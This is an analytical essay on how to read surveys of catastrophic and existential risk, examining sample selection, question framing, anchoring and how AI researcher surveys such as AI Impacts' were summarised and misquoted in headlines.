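|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | Attendees | 21 | When will AI reach certain human-level milestones? | Median date for a 50% chance of passing the Turing test, a test of human-like conversation: 2040 |
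| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | Attendees | 35 | When will machines reach human-level intelligence? | Median date for a 50% chance: 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, published 2014 | About 550 | 170 | If human-level machine intelligence exists, what will its long-run effect be? | Mean of 18% for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
| Denkenberger, 2018 | 31 | 7 | How much would a full-scale nuclear war harm the long-term future? | Used in a model that put the loss at about 0.29% of the future's potential per year |
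| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 | 44 | Will the future be drastically worse than it could have been because of (a) too little technical safety research, or (b) AI systems not doing what their deployers intended? | Medians of 20% for (a) and 30% for (b) |

Attendance can also select for beliefs other than concern. People who go to a conference on artificial general intelligence are likely to think it can be built, and perhaps fairly soon, so the dates from the first two polls may be earlier than those AI researchers at large would give. One of the seven answers in Denkenberger's survey was his own.

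Müller and Bostrom's poll is the most informative about selection, because they reported each group separately:

| Group | Asked | Answered | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
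| The most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |

The groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest probabilities. One of the two Oxford conferences was about the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence, and participants in the two conferences put the risk of catastrophe at four times the Greek association's figure. They made up 20% of the people asked but 42% of those who answered, so they had a large influence on the combined estimate of 18%.

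A simple adjustment shows how large. Weight each group's mean by the number of people asked instead of the number who answered:

(111 × 24% + 88 × 18% + 100 × 8% + 250 × 6%) / 549 ≈ 12%.

The adjustment lowers the headline figure from 18% to 12%, although nobody's answer has changed. It assumes that the people who answered in each group were typical of that group, which is doubtful where nine out of ten did not reply. It also gives the Greek association the most weight just because it had the longest mailing list. The 12% is therefore no more correct than the 18%. Both depend on a choice about whose opinion should count, and quoting only the combined figure hides that choice.

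The missing answers could move the mean much further. About 380 of the 550 people did not reply. The mean would have been under 6% if they had all answered 0%, and about 75% if they had all answered 100%. Neither extreme is realistic, but the 170 answers alone cannot rule out a mean well away from 18%.

Bensinger was unusually open about who had answered. He listed the organisations he had contacted and explained why the figure of 117 was approximate. At OpenAI, his contact posted the survey in a channel with 85 members, told people to reply only if they fitted the description, and estimated how many of them did. Bensinger also checked whether his own colleagues were over-represented. MIRI staff were about 15% of those invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer (5 of 27). That difference is small, but 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer. Nobody named DeepMind, though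 he had contacted people there. He warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied.

Even someone inside a community can misjudge its opinions. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a statement close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did safety or strategy research, 11 (58%) gave a probability that high.

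In a comment on the 2021 results, Aird pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2008 one, had produced notably lower figures on somewhat similar questions. Aird found this puzzling, partly because each survey had "a decent number of participants". But Aird's footnote reports only 13 participants for the 2008 survey, and with a sample that small, chance alone could account for a large gap. The 2008 question was also narrower, covering only extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100.

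### When a specialist sample is the right one

Someone might reply that a poll on a technical subject should select its respondents. Nobody would ask a random sample of the public whether a reactor design is safe. On this view, the 2008 organisers were right to ask people who had thought about catastrophe, even though such people are unusual.

A poll of specialists doesn't need to represent the public, but it does need to select people for what they know rather than what they have concluded. One practical test is whether two people with the same knowledge and opposite opinions were equally likely to be included. A list of everyone who has published in certain journals comes fairly close to passing, and the large surveys of AI researchers chose people in roughly this way. A poll of people attending a conference on catastrophe fails, because those who think the danger is exaggerated are less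 likely to attend.

The respondents must also be specialists in the question itself, and the question must be one on which expertise is possible. Beard and colleagues cite Granger Morgan, an authority on expert elicitation, who warns against relying on subjective opinion about highly ambiguous phenomena for which there may be no reliable expertise. Virologists have seen epidemics, though none that killed a billion people, but nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

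The survey's rows differ in whether relevant specialists existed. If the virologists and biosecurity specialists in Oxford had estimated the chance of a pandemic that kills at least a million people, they would have been a reasonable, though tiny, specialist sample. No established field covered the overall risk of extinction, and the respondents' knowledge of separate dangers only partly made up for that.

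Sometimes a poll's user is interested only in the people who attended. A historian might want to know what people at an early meeting on global catastrophic risk believed in 2008, or an organiser might want to choose topics for the next one. It doesn't matter to either of them that attendees worry more than other scientists. They need to know only how many attendees answered, and whether those who left their forms blank thought differently.

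## Checking how the question and the setting shaped the answers

Even a poll of the right people records only their answers to one version of a question, on one form, in one place. Most people work out a probability of human extinction only when asked, so the causes listed on the form or the last number they saw can affect their answer.

Psychologists measure these effects by giving different groups different versions of the same question. As far as the published record shows, nobody did this in Oxford in 2008, so the size of each effect there is unknown. A reader can still work out which effects were likely and which way they would have pushed the answers.

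### Listing the causes

The best-known experiment on the unpacking effect is about cars that won't start. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed experienced mechanics a tree diagram that sorted everything that could go wrong into seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and asked how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Another group of mechanics saw the tree with three of the branches missing.

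The mechanics with the shorter tree should have moved all the failures from the missing branches into "all other problems". If the missing branches accounted for 40 failures in 100, "all other problems" should have grown by 40. It grew by much less, because people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out. People also judged a branch more important when the experimenters split it in two.

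The 2008 survey had separate rows for nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, and for natural and engineered pandemics, but only one row for superintelligent AI. Separate rows for AI accidents and AI misuse might have produced a higher total for AI.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the mechanics' mistake: people may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Such trust would have been reasonable in Oxford, where the organisers had just edited a book on the subject. But Sandberg and Bostrom invited respondents to add other risks, which should have reminded them that the list was incomplete.

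In the car experiment the answers had to add up to 100, so one branch could grow only if another shrank. In a survey about extinction the total isn't fixed, and listing causes can raise it. Tversky and Koehler explain this in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people generally give the longer description a higher probability.

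In their theory, each description has a level of support, written *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of extinction is its share of the total support:

P(extinction) = s(extinction) / [s(extinction) + s(survival)]

Suppose extinction has a support of 1 and survival has a support of 9. The judged probability of extinction is then 1/10, or 10%. If the question replaces "extinction" with two specific causes, which have supports of 0.8 and 0.7 when people consider them separately, support for extinction rises to 1.5 and the probability rises to 1.5/10.5, or about 14%. If the question instead describes ways humanity might survive, and this raises support for survival from 9 to 12 while support for extinction stays at 1, the probability falls to 1/13, or about 8%.

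The 2008 survey listed eight possible causes of death and apparently no reasons people might survive. If the list affected the overall estimate at all, it probably raised it. Whether it had an effect depends partly on whether respondents read the list before giving that estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the table on their first page by extinction median, but the plots in Appendix A follow a different order, starting with nuclear terrorism and ending with the total risk. If that was also the questionnaire's order, respondents considered all eight causes before they gave an overall figure. But Sandberg and Bostrom may have put the total last only because totals usually go there.

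A higher answer may be a better one if the form reminded someone of a risk they had forgotten, such as engineered pandemics.

### What the eight causes add up to

The eight extinction medians in the 2008 table add up to slightly less than the overall median:

5 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 17.58%

Simple addition is not quite right, because humanity can die out only once and the row for all wars already includes nuclear war. A better method is to leave out nuclear war, treat the other seven causes as independent and multiply the chances of surviving each:

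0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.844, and 1 − 0.844 = 0.156, or 15.6%.

The overall median of 19% is 3.4 percentage points higher than the combined risk from the listed causes. Causes missing from the list could explain the difference if their combined risk were about 4%. That is plausible, since respondents suggested asteroids, ecological crises and several others.

The gap could also come from using medians, which need not add up even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose three people consider three causes of extinction, and each gives 9% to a different cause and 0% to the other two. Each person's total is 9%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each cause is 0%, so those medians add up to 0%.

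The error can also go the other way. Suppose each person gives 5% to two causes and 0% to the third, and each gives the 0% to a different cause. Everyone's total is 10%, but the median for every cause is 5%, so the medians add up to 15%. Means don't have this problem if everyone answers every question, because the means for the separate causes then add up to the mean of people's totals. But Sandberg and Bostrom published only medians.

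The gap therefore cannot show how much risk respondents saw in unlisted causes. It also can't rule out unpacking, even though support theory predicts that the probabilities of separate causes will add up to more than the probability of the whole, and here they add up to less. This is because the list is incomplete, and respondents who gave the overall figure last had already seen extinction broken down into causes.

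The 15.6% depends on how much the rows overlap. If respondents expected nanotechnology weapons to be used only in wars, the row for all wars already includes them, and leaving out their separate row lowers the combined figure to 11.1%.

The comparison shows that the overall median is roughly the same size as the medians for the separate causes. An overall median of 60% would have been hard to explain. A stricter check requires each person's answers, because a consistent respondent's overall estimate must be at least as high as their highest estimate for a single cause and no higher than the sum of their estimates for all causes, including any not on the form. Appendix A plots each question separately, so readers cannot match one person's answers across questions.

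Medians also complicate the row for superintelligent AI, where the figure is 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Suppose five people give these answers:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a billion dead | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Human extinction | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 5% |

Four of the five consider extinction less likely than a billion deaths, yet the medians are equal. Rounding could also make the medians equal, since someone who leans towards 5% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction may well write 5% for both. The equal medians therefore don't prove that most respondents expected that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

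### Numbers already in view

People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when it concerns something else, an effect called anchoring. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 74 people how many Americans died each year from a list of causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the truth. The group with the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which the researchers thought might be due to anchoring.

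The two groups still ranked the causes in almost the same order, and their average estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. If anchors affect extinction estimates the same way, the ranking in the 2008 table is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Respondents in 2008 could have anchored on their own earlier answers. For all wars, the medians were 98% for a million deaths, 30% for a billion and 4% for extinction. Someone who filled in the million column first would have started from a very high number and might not have come down far enough, while starting with extinction might have led to lower numbers throughout. Respondents could also have anchored on any probability a lecturer had mentioned that week.

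### What comes easily to mind

The availability heuristic usually works because common things are generally easier to recall, as Tversky and Kahneman (1973) point out in *Availability*. It fails when something is memorable for another reason.

Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which of two causes killed more Americans. They regarded the League members as some of the best-informed citizens in town. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. The students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many. Tornadoes make the news far more often than asthma attacks.

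In a later experiment, the researchers explained these biases and asked people to avoid them, but people could not. Several speakers at the conference where the Oxford survey was taken were due to discuss errors of judgement, but hearing about a bias does little to protect people from it.

Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people have to judge its probability partly by how easily they can imagine it. Four days of lectures on catastrophe make it easier to imagine, and this availability effect probably raised the estimates, especially for dangers with a vivid story, such as nanotechnology weapons.

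### Percentages and odds

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found the largest known effect on extinction estimates. As a comparison for its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates online. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

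The institute then gave the same group a different form. It first listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It next asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster.

| Event by 2100 | Percentage form | "1 in X" form with examples | The second estimate is lower by a factor of |
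|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute changed both the response format and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The format may explain part of the result. People generally perceive "1 in 20 people" as riskier than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who wants to express a small risk may therefore choose a lower probability when answering in odds.

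The examples probably mattered more. In an interview published as *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in which the institute removed the rarest examples. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no particular number in mind and meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything mentioned.

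One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested a way to separate the effect of answering in odds from the effect of seeing rare examples. Some people would see the rare examples written as percentages, and others would answer in odds after seeing everyday examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

Lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. Karger tried a similar exercise on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning as an example, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, closer to the correct figure, which Karger gave as about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can check an estimate of deaths from stings against records, but they have no such check for extinction.

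Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalled that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was optimistic and then answered about 15%. Many people would call 15% alarming, so people can mean very different numbers by "optimistic".

In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the odds form on experts or on superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-range prediction. In a comment under the institute's announcement, one of its employees expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could be huge. If the effect were a thousand times weaker, an estimate of 5%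 would still fall to less than 0.01%.

The format of a question can affect even experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked AI researchers for predictions in two ways. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%. Others gave a number of years and asked for the probability that the event would happen within that time. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question, and the paper averages the two sets of answers.

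At least half of the 2008 respondents who estimated the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic gave 0.05% or less. Since they were not confined to answers between 1% and 99%, it is hard to believe that a different form would have lowered their answers as drastically as it lowered the public's.

Small estimates also tend to be too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains that people tend to avoid answers close to 0% or 100%, and that random errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone whose considered view is 0.1% can err by at most 0.1 percentage points downwards but by much more upwards. Both effects would tend to inflate the estimates for the rarest risks in the 2008 table and lower the 98% for wars. They matter much less for the overall 19%.

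The number of questions may have mattered too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who marked several probabilities on one line and seemed to space the marks to look good. The 2008 survey asked for 25 numbers, and someone giving that many may start to prefer orderly-looking sequences, such as 30%, 10% and 1%.

### The Harvard book talk

People at a conference also hear arguments and talk to one another before they answer. Nobody measured how the Oxford conference changed opinions, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how opinions changed at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated.

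Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then spent 35 minutes asking questions and raising objections, including that language models may understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended the event. An anonymous online survey received 129 responses before it and 113 after it, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after responses of 89 people. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

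| 89 matched respondents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range | 40–60% (midpoint 50%) | 60–80% (midpoint 70%) |
| Mean, using the midpoints | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Most of the 89 people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose by 20 points because it can only jump from one range's midpoint to the next, and a few people near the middle were enough to move it. The mean rose by 6.4 points, which is a better measure of the overall change.

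The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The fall among experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for it weak. Before the event, people's estimates did not correlate significantly with their familiarity. Afterwards, less familiar people tended to give higher estimates.

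Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as people updating their beliefs in response to arguments. Reasonable people would then show this pattern, because someone who has never heard an argument has more to learn from it than someone who has known it for years. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. By contrast, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament argued for four months without either side materially changing the other's views.

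Social pressure could produce much the same pattern. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI threatens humanity may feel they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. Newcomers have the fewest reasons of their own to resist that pressure. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but a persuasive speaker could also cause that rise with a bad argument.

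The study had no comparison group. If a similar audience had heard an equally able sceptic and the newcomers had moved 12 points down, it would be clear that the direction depended on who was speaking. Without such a test, learning and pressure are both plausible explanations, and probably both contributed. The later survey deserves more weight if people learned something, because their estimates were then better informed, but the earlier one deserves more if they felt pressure, because their first answers were more honest.

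Kestin and Soares list several other limitations. The audience had chosen a talk with a provocative title, many attendees did not complete the surveys, and the event had only one speaker. Moving an answer by one range could mean a change of 5 points near the ends of the scale or 20 in the middle. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and did so only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed their idea of how much they had known. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

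The wording makes the 70% easy to misquote. Kestin and Soares took the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%, but told their audience to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The question therefore asks for a conditional probability, the risk if nobody intervenes. Suppose someone puts the risk at 60% without intervention and 10% with it, and thinks intervention is as likely as not. Their overall estimate is 35%, but they should answer 60% to the Harvard question. The clause appeared in both surveys, so it can't explain the rise, but it may have pushed both sets of answers up.

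Many of the 2008 respondents were probably like the Harvard experts when answering about their own subjects and like the Harvard newcomers when answering about other subjects. A lecture on nanotechnology may have changed a virologist's answers about nanotechnology but not those about pandemics. The Oxford speakers also disagreed with one another. Those who said that nuclear war and nuclear terrorism could not wipe out humanity may have lowered the estimates for both.

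### Which way the effects pushed in 2008

| Influence | Likely effect on the 2008 extinction estimates |
|---|---|
| Listing causes of death but no ways to survive | Up, for the overall 19%, if respondents read the list first |
| Vivid dangers, fresh from the lectures | Up |
| Reluctance to write numbers near zero | Up, mainly for the rarest causes |
| Causes missing from the list | Down, for the overall 19%, if respondents overlooked them |
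| Anchoring | Unknown, because the layout and any numbers mentioned at the conference are unknown |
| Percentages instead of odds | Unknown; up among the public, untested on people like these |
| Lectures and conversation | Unknown; probably different for each hazard |

"Up" here means higher than the same people would have answered without that influence, not necessarily higher than the true risk. More of the known effects push answers up than down, so a different form or a quieter setting would more likely have produced an overall median below 19% than above it. No experiment has measured these effects on people like the Oxford participants, so nobody can say how far below, and a single strong effect could outweigh all the others.

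## Checking how a set of answers was turned into a headline

A poll produces a list of numbers, and somebody has to choose one number or sentence to publish. The same answers can honestly support very different headlines. Suppose five people put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

| Summary | Result | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Describing the middle respondent |
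| Mean | 13.2% | Combining the views when any of the five could be right |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | Combining views that differ by factors of ten or more |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | Measuring how common a level of concern is |

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five answers is right but has no idea which. But most of the mean here comes from the single answer of 50%.

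The geometric mean of odds takes more explaining. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. To combine five answers, multiply their odds, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability:

(0.001/0.999 × 0.01/0.99 × 0.05/0.95 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.036, and 0.036 / 1.036 ≈ 3.5%.

This method treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, which makes sense for rare events. But it also lets one tiny answer change the result a lot. If the most optimistic person had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 3.5% to 1.4%, while the median would stay the same and the mean would barely move. A single answer of 0% makes the result 0%.

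The share in a headline depends on the threshold the writer chooses. Of the same five people, 80% put the risk at 1% or more, 60% put it below 10%, and 20% put it at 50% or more. The exact wording also matters, because 40% gave a risk of at least 10%, but only 20% gave a risk of more than 10%.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023 several writers told the public that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group reports that it contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses (17%).

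AI Impacts put one question about extinction to a random subset of respondents and a similar question to another. In the first subset, 149 people gave a probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5%. In the second, 162 people estimated the chance of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10%. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, counted 81 of the 162 at 10% or higher. That is the "half" in the public claim, which lost detail as it spread:

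| Version | Who answered | Cause | Outcome | Number or response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The survey question | Authors at two conferences | Failure to control AI | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 answers; 17% responded to the survey |
| Essay in the New York Times | "Top academics and researchers" | Future AI systems | Extinction or similar disempowerment | "Over 700" |
| Column in Stuff | AI academics and researchers | Future AI systems | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 700 |
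| Tristan Harris's website | AI researchers | Failure to control AI | Extinction | None |
| Essay in Time | AI researchers | AI | Extinction | None |

The New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), stated the full outcome but gave the number of people who answered any part of the survey, and Stuff (2023) repeated that number. The essay also described the respondents as the people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts had selected them because they had published papers, wherever they worked. That description supports the essay's best-known image, in which half the engineers who built an aeroplane think there is a 10% chance it will crash.

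In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Tegmark (2023) left both loss of control and disempowerment out of his description of the survey question. The first omission matters because AI Impacts had asked other people about AI in general, and their median was 5%. Tegmark's sentence therefore combines the 10% from one question with the wording of the other. The two medians are inconsistent, since anyone who puts 10% on extinction through loss of control should put at least 10% on extinction from AI by any route. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* went further and left the 10% out of its headline, although someone who puts the risk at one in a million also believes that AI "could" cause extinction.

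The difference between 5% and 10% is smaller than it looks. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, called the difference weird when announcing the results. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) suggests that it might arise because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. A handful of respondents can then move the median from one figure to the other.

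### Which objections survive

Sundin's main objection, that 162 answers from 4,271 people is a response rate of 4%, is mistaken. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group gives most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, to keep the survey short. Suppose a pollster invites 4,000 people, 680 reply, and a random quarter of those see a certain question. The pollster gets 170 answers, which is 4% of 4,000, but three-quarters of the people invited would never have seen the question. The fair comparison is with the other 1,000, so the response rate is still 17%.

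In 2023, about 96% of people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Some of the 738 responses in 2022 were incomplete, so drop-out may have mattered more that year. The small number of answers makes the result less precise. If 162 people are a random sample of the 738 and half of them give a probability of at least 10%, the share among all 738 could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 57%.

The people who never replied, 83% of those contacted in 2022 and 85% in 2023, are a more serious problem. AI Impacts took sensible precautions in 2023 by offering $50, sending reminders and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Its best evidence against bias from non-response is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so the result does not depend on enthusiasts for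 the subject.

Researchers' opinions still affected whether they took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unconcerned researchers never opened the survey.

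A short calculation shows how much this could matter. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. They were 15% of those invited. For half of everyone invited to hold that view, the share among the other 85% would have to be at least

(50% − 0.15 × 57.8%) / 0.85 ≈ 48.6%.

If the people who didn't respond were ten percentage points less likely than respondents to give an answer of 5% or more, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. But even if they were only half as likely to give such an answer, a third of everyone invited would still put the risk at 5% or more. The survey is therefore good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but weak evidence of their median estimate.

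Dietterich also objected that some questions told people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. The objection is fair for the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Like the Harvard question, it asks for a conditional probability, which is higher than the overall risk for anyone who doubts that such machines will ever exist. The questions about extinction don't include that assumption, so they are the better source for a headline.

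The most damaging objection to the public claim is that nobody can get a probability of extinction alone from the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. AI Impacts accepts the related point that it cannot tell how much of each answer refers to literal extinction and how much to humans permanently losing power. It has some evidence that the share for extinction is low, including written comments about other outcomes.

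Some critics focus instead on the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has increasingly focused on dangers from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that more and more people are reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI companies and regulation. Grace replied that colleagues at AI Impacts hold more varied views than people think, and said that one of the best pieces on the counterarguments was Grace's own. Complaints about specific wording are more useful than the complaint about money, but the funding is a good reason to read the questions closely, and AI Impacts has published them.

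Finally, Dietterich doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully. AI Impacts largely agrees and describes the answers as rough estimates. In its view, they matter mainly because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried. The survey found a sizeable minority who were, which is enough to refute that assumption.

### The 2023 round

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe a larger survey round from October 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. Each respondent saw at most one of three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment, but nearly all answered the broader question about good and bad outcomes.

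| Question | 2022: answers, mean, median | 2023: answers, mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 149; 15.7%; 5% | 1,321; 16.2%; 5% |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 162; 20.5%; 10% | 661; 19.4%; 10% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 14.4%; 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines outperform humans at every task | 559; 14%; 5% | 2,704; 9%; 5% |

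As in 2022, people oddly gave a higher probability to the narrower event, and this time the groups were large enough to test whether chance explains it. The means differ by 3.2 points, which is 2.7 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between random groups this large. Chance alone would produce a gap this big in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The words "human inability to control" probably raised the answers, perhaps because they bring a particular story to mind, so a writer who quotes the 10% should also quote those words.

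The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points, for example from 1% to 20%. The geometric mean of odds would not help with the broader question, at least in 2022, because a quarter of respondents answered 0%, which would make the result zero.

A journalist could therefore take 5%, 10%, 16% or 19% from the 2023 round and report any of them as what researchers think. The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Grace and colleagues once mistakenly describe some of these people as giving "greater than 10%", although their chart counts answers of 10% or higher. Because so many people choose exactly 10%, the share above 10% could be much smaller than the share at or above it.

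Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* chose the lowest number and made it sound as if researchers agreed on it. Its opening sentence describes AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but the median answer to the question about control was 10%. Gizmodo combined the number from the general question with the wording of the narrow one, the reverse of Tegmark's mistake.

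Headlines about dates involve even more processing. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. To get that year, they fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found where the average crossed 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Averaging can also produce a view that nobody holds. If one person sees a 90% chance that such machines will exist within ten years and another sees a 10% chance, their average is 50%.

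AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In July 2025, Grace replied to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results should be out soon, but in June 2026 the FAQ still listed them as "coming soon". The latest published answers are from 2023, before three years of very fast progress in AI.

### The Yale chief executives

The AI Impacts surveys have a defined population and published questions. A poll of company bosses in June 2023 had neither, and it produced an even more dramatic headline. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at Yale, held an online meeting for more than 250 leaders from business, government, universities and entertainment. During the event 119 chief executives answered a survey, and Sonnenfeld gave the results to CNN. Egan, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, reported the following division:

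| Could AI destroy humanity? | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in five years | 8% | 10 |
| Yes, in ten years | 34% | 40 |
| Never, and "not worried" | 58% | 69 |

The 42% in the headline is the sum of the first two rows, or about 50 people. None of them gave a probability, and an executive who put the chance at one in ten thousand could truthfully agree that AI "could" destroy humanity. The 42% therefore cannot be compared with the 19% from Oxford or the 5% from AI Impacts.

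CNN did not print the question. If the three answers in its report were the only ones on offer, there was no option for someone who thought AI could destroy humanity in thirty years, who thought it possible but was not worried, or who didn't know. That would push such people towards one of two extreme positions, and the headline would depend on which one they disliked less.

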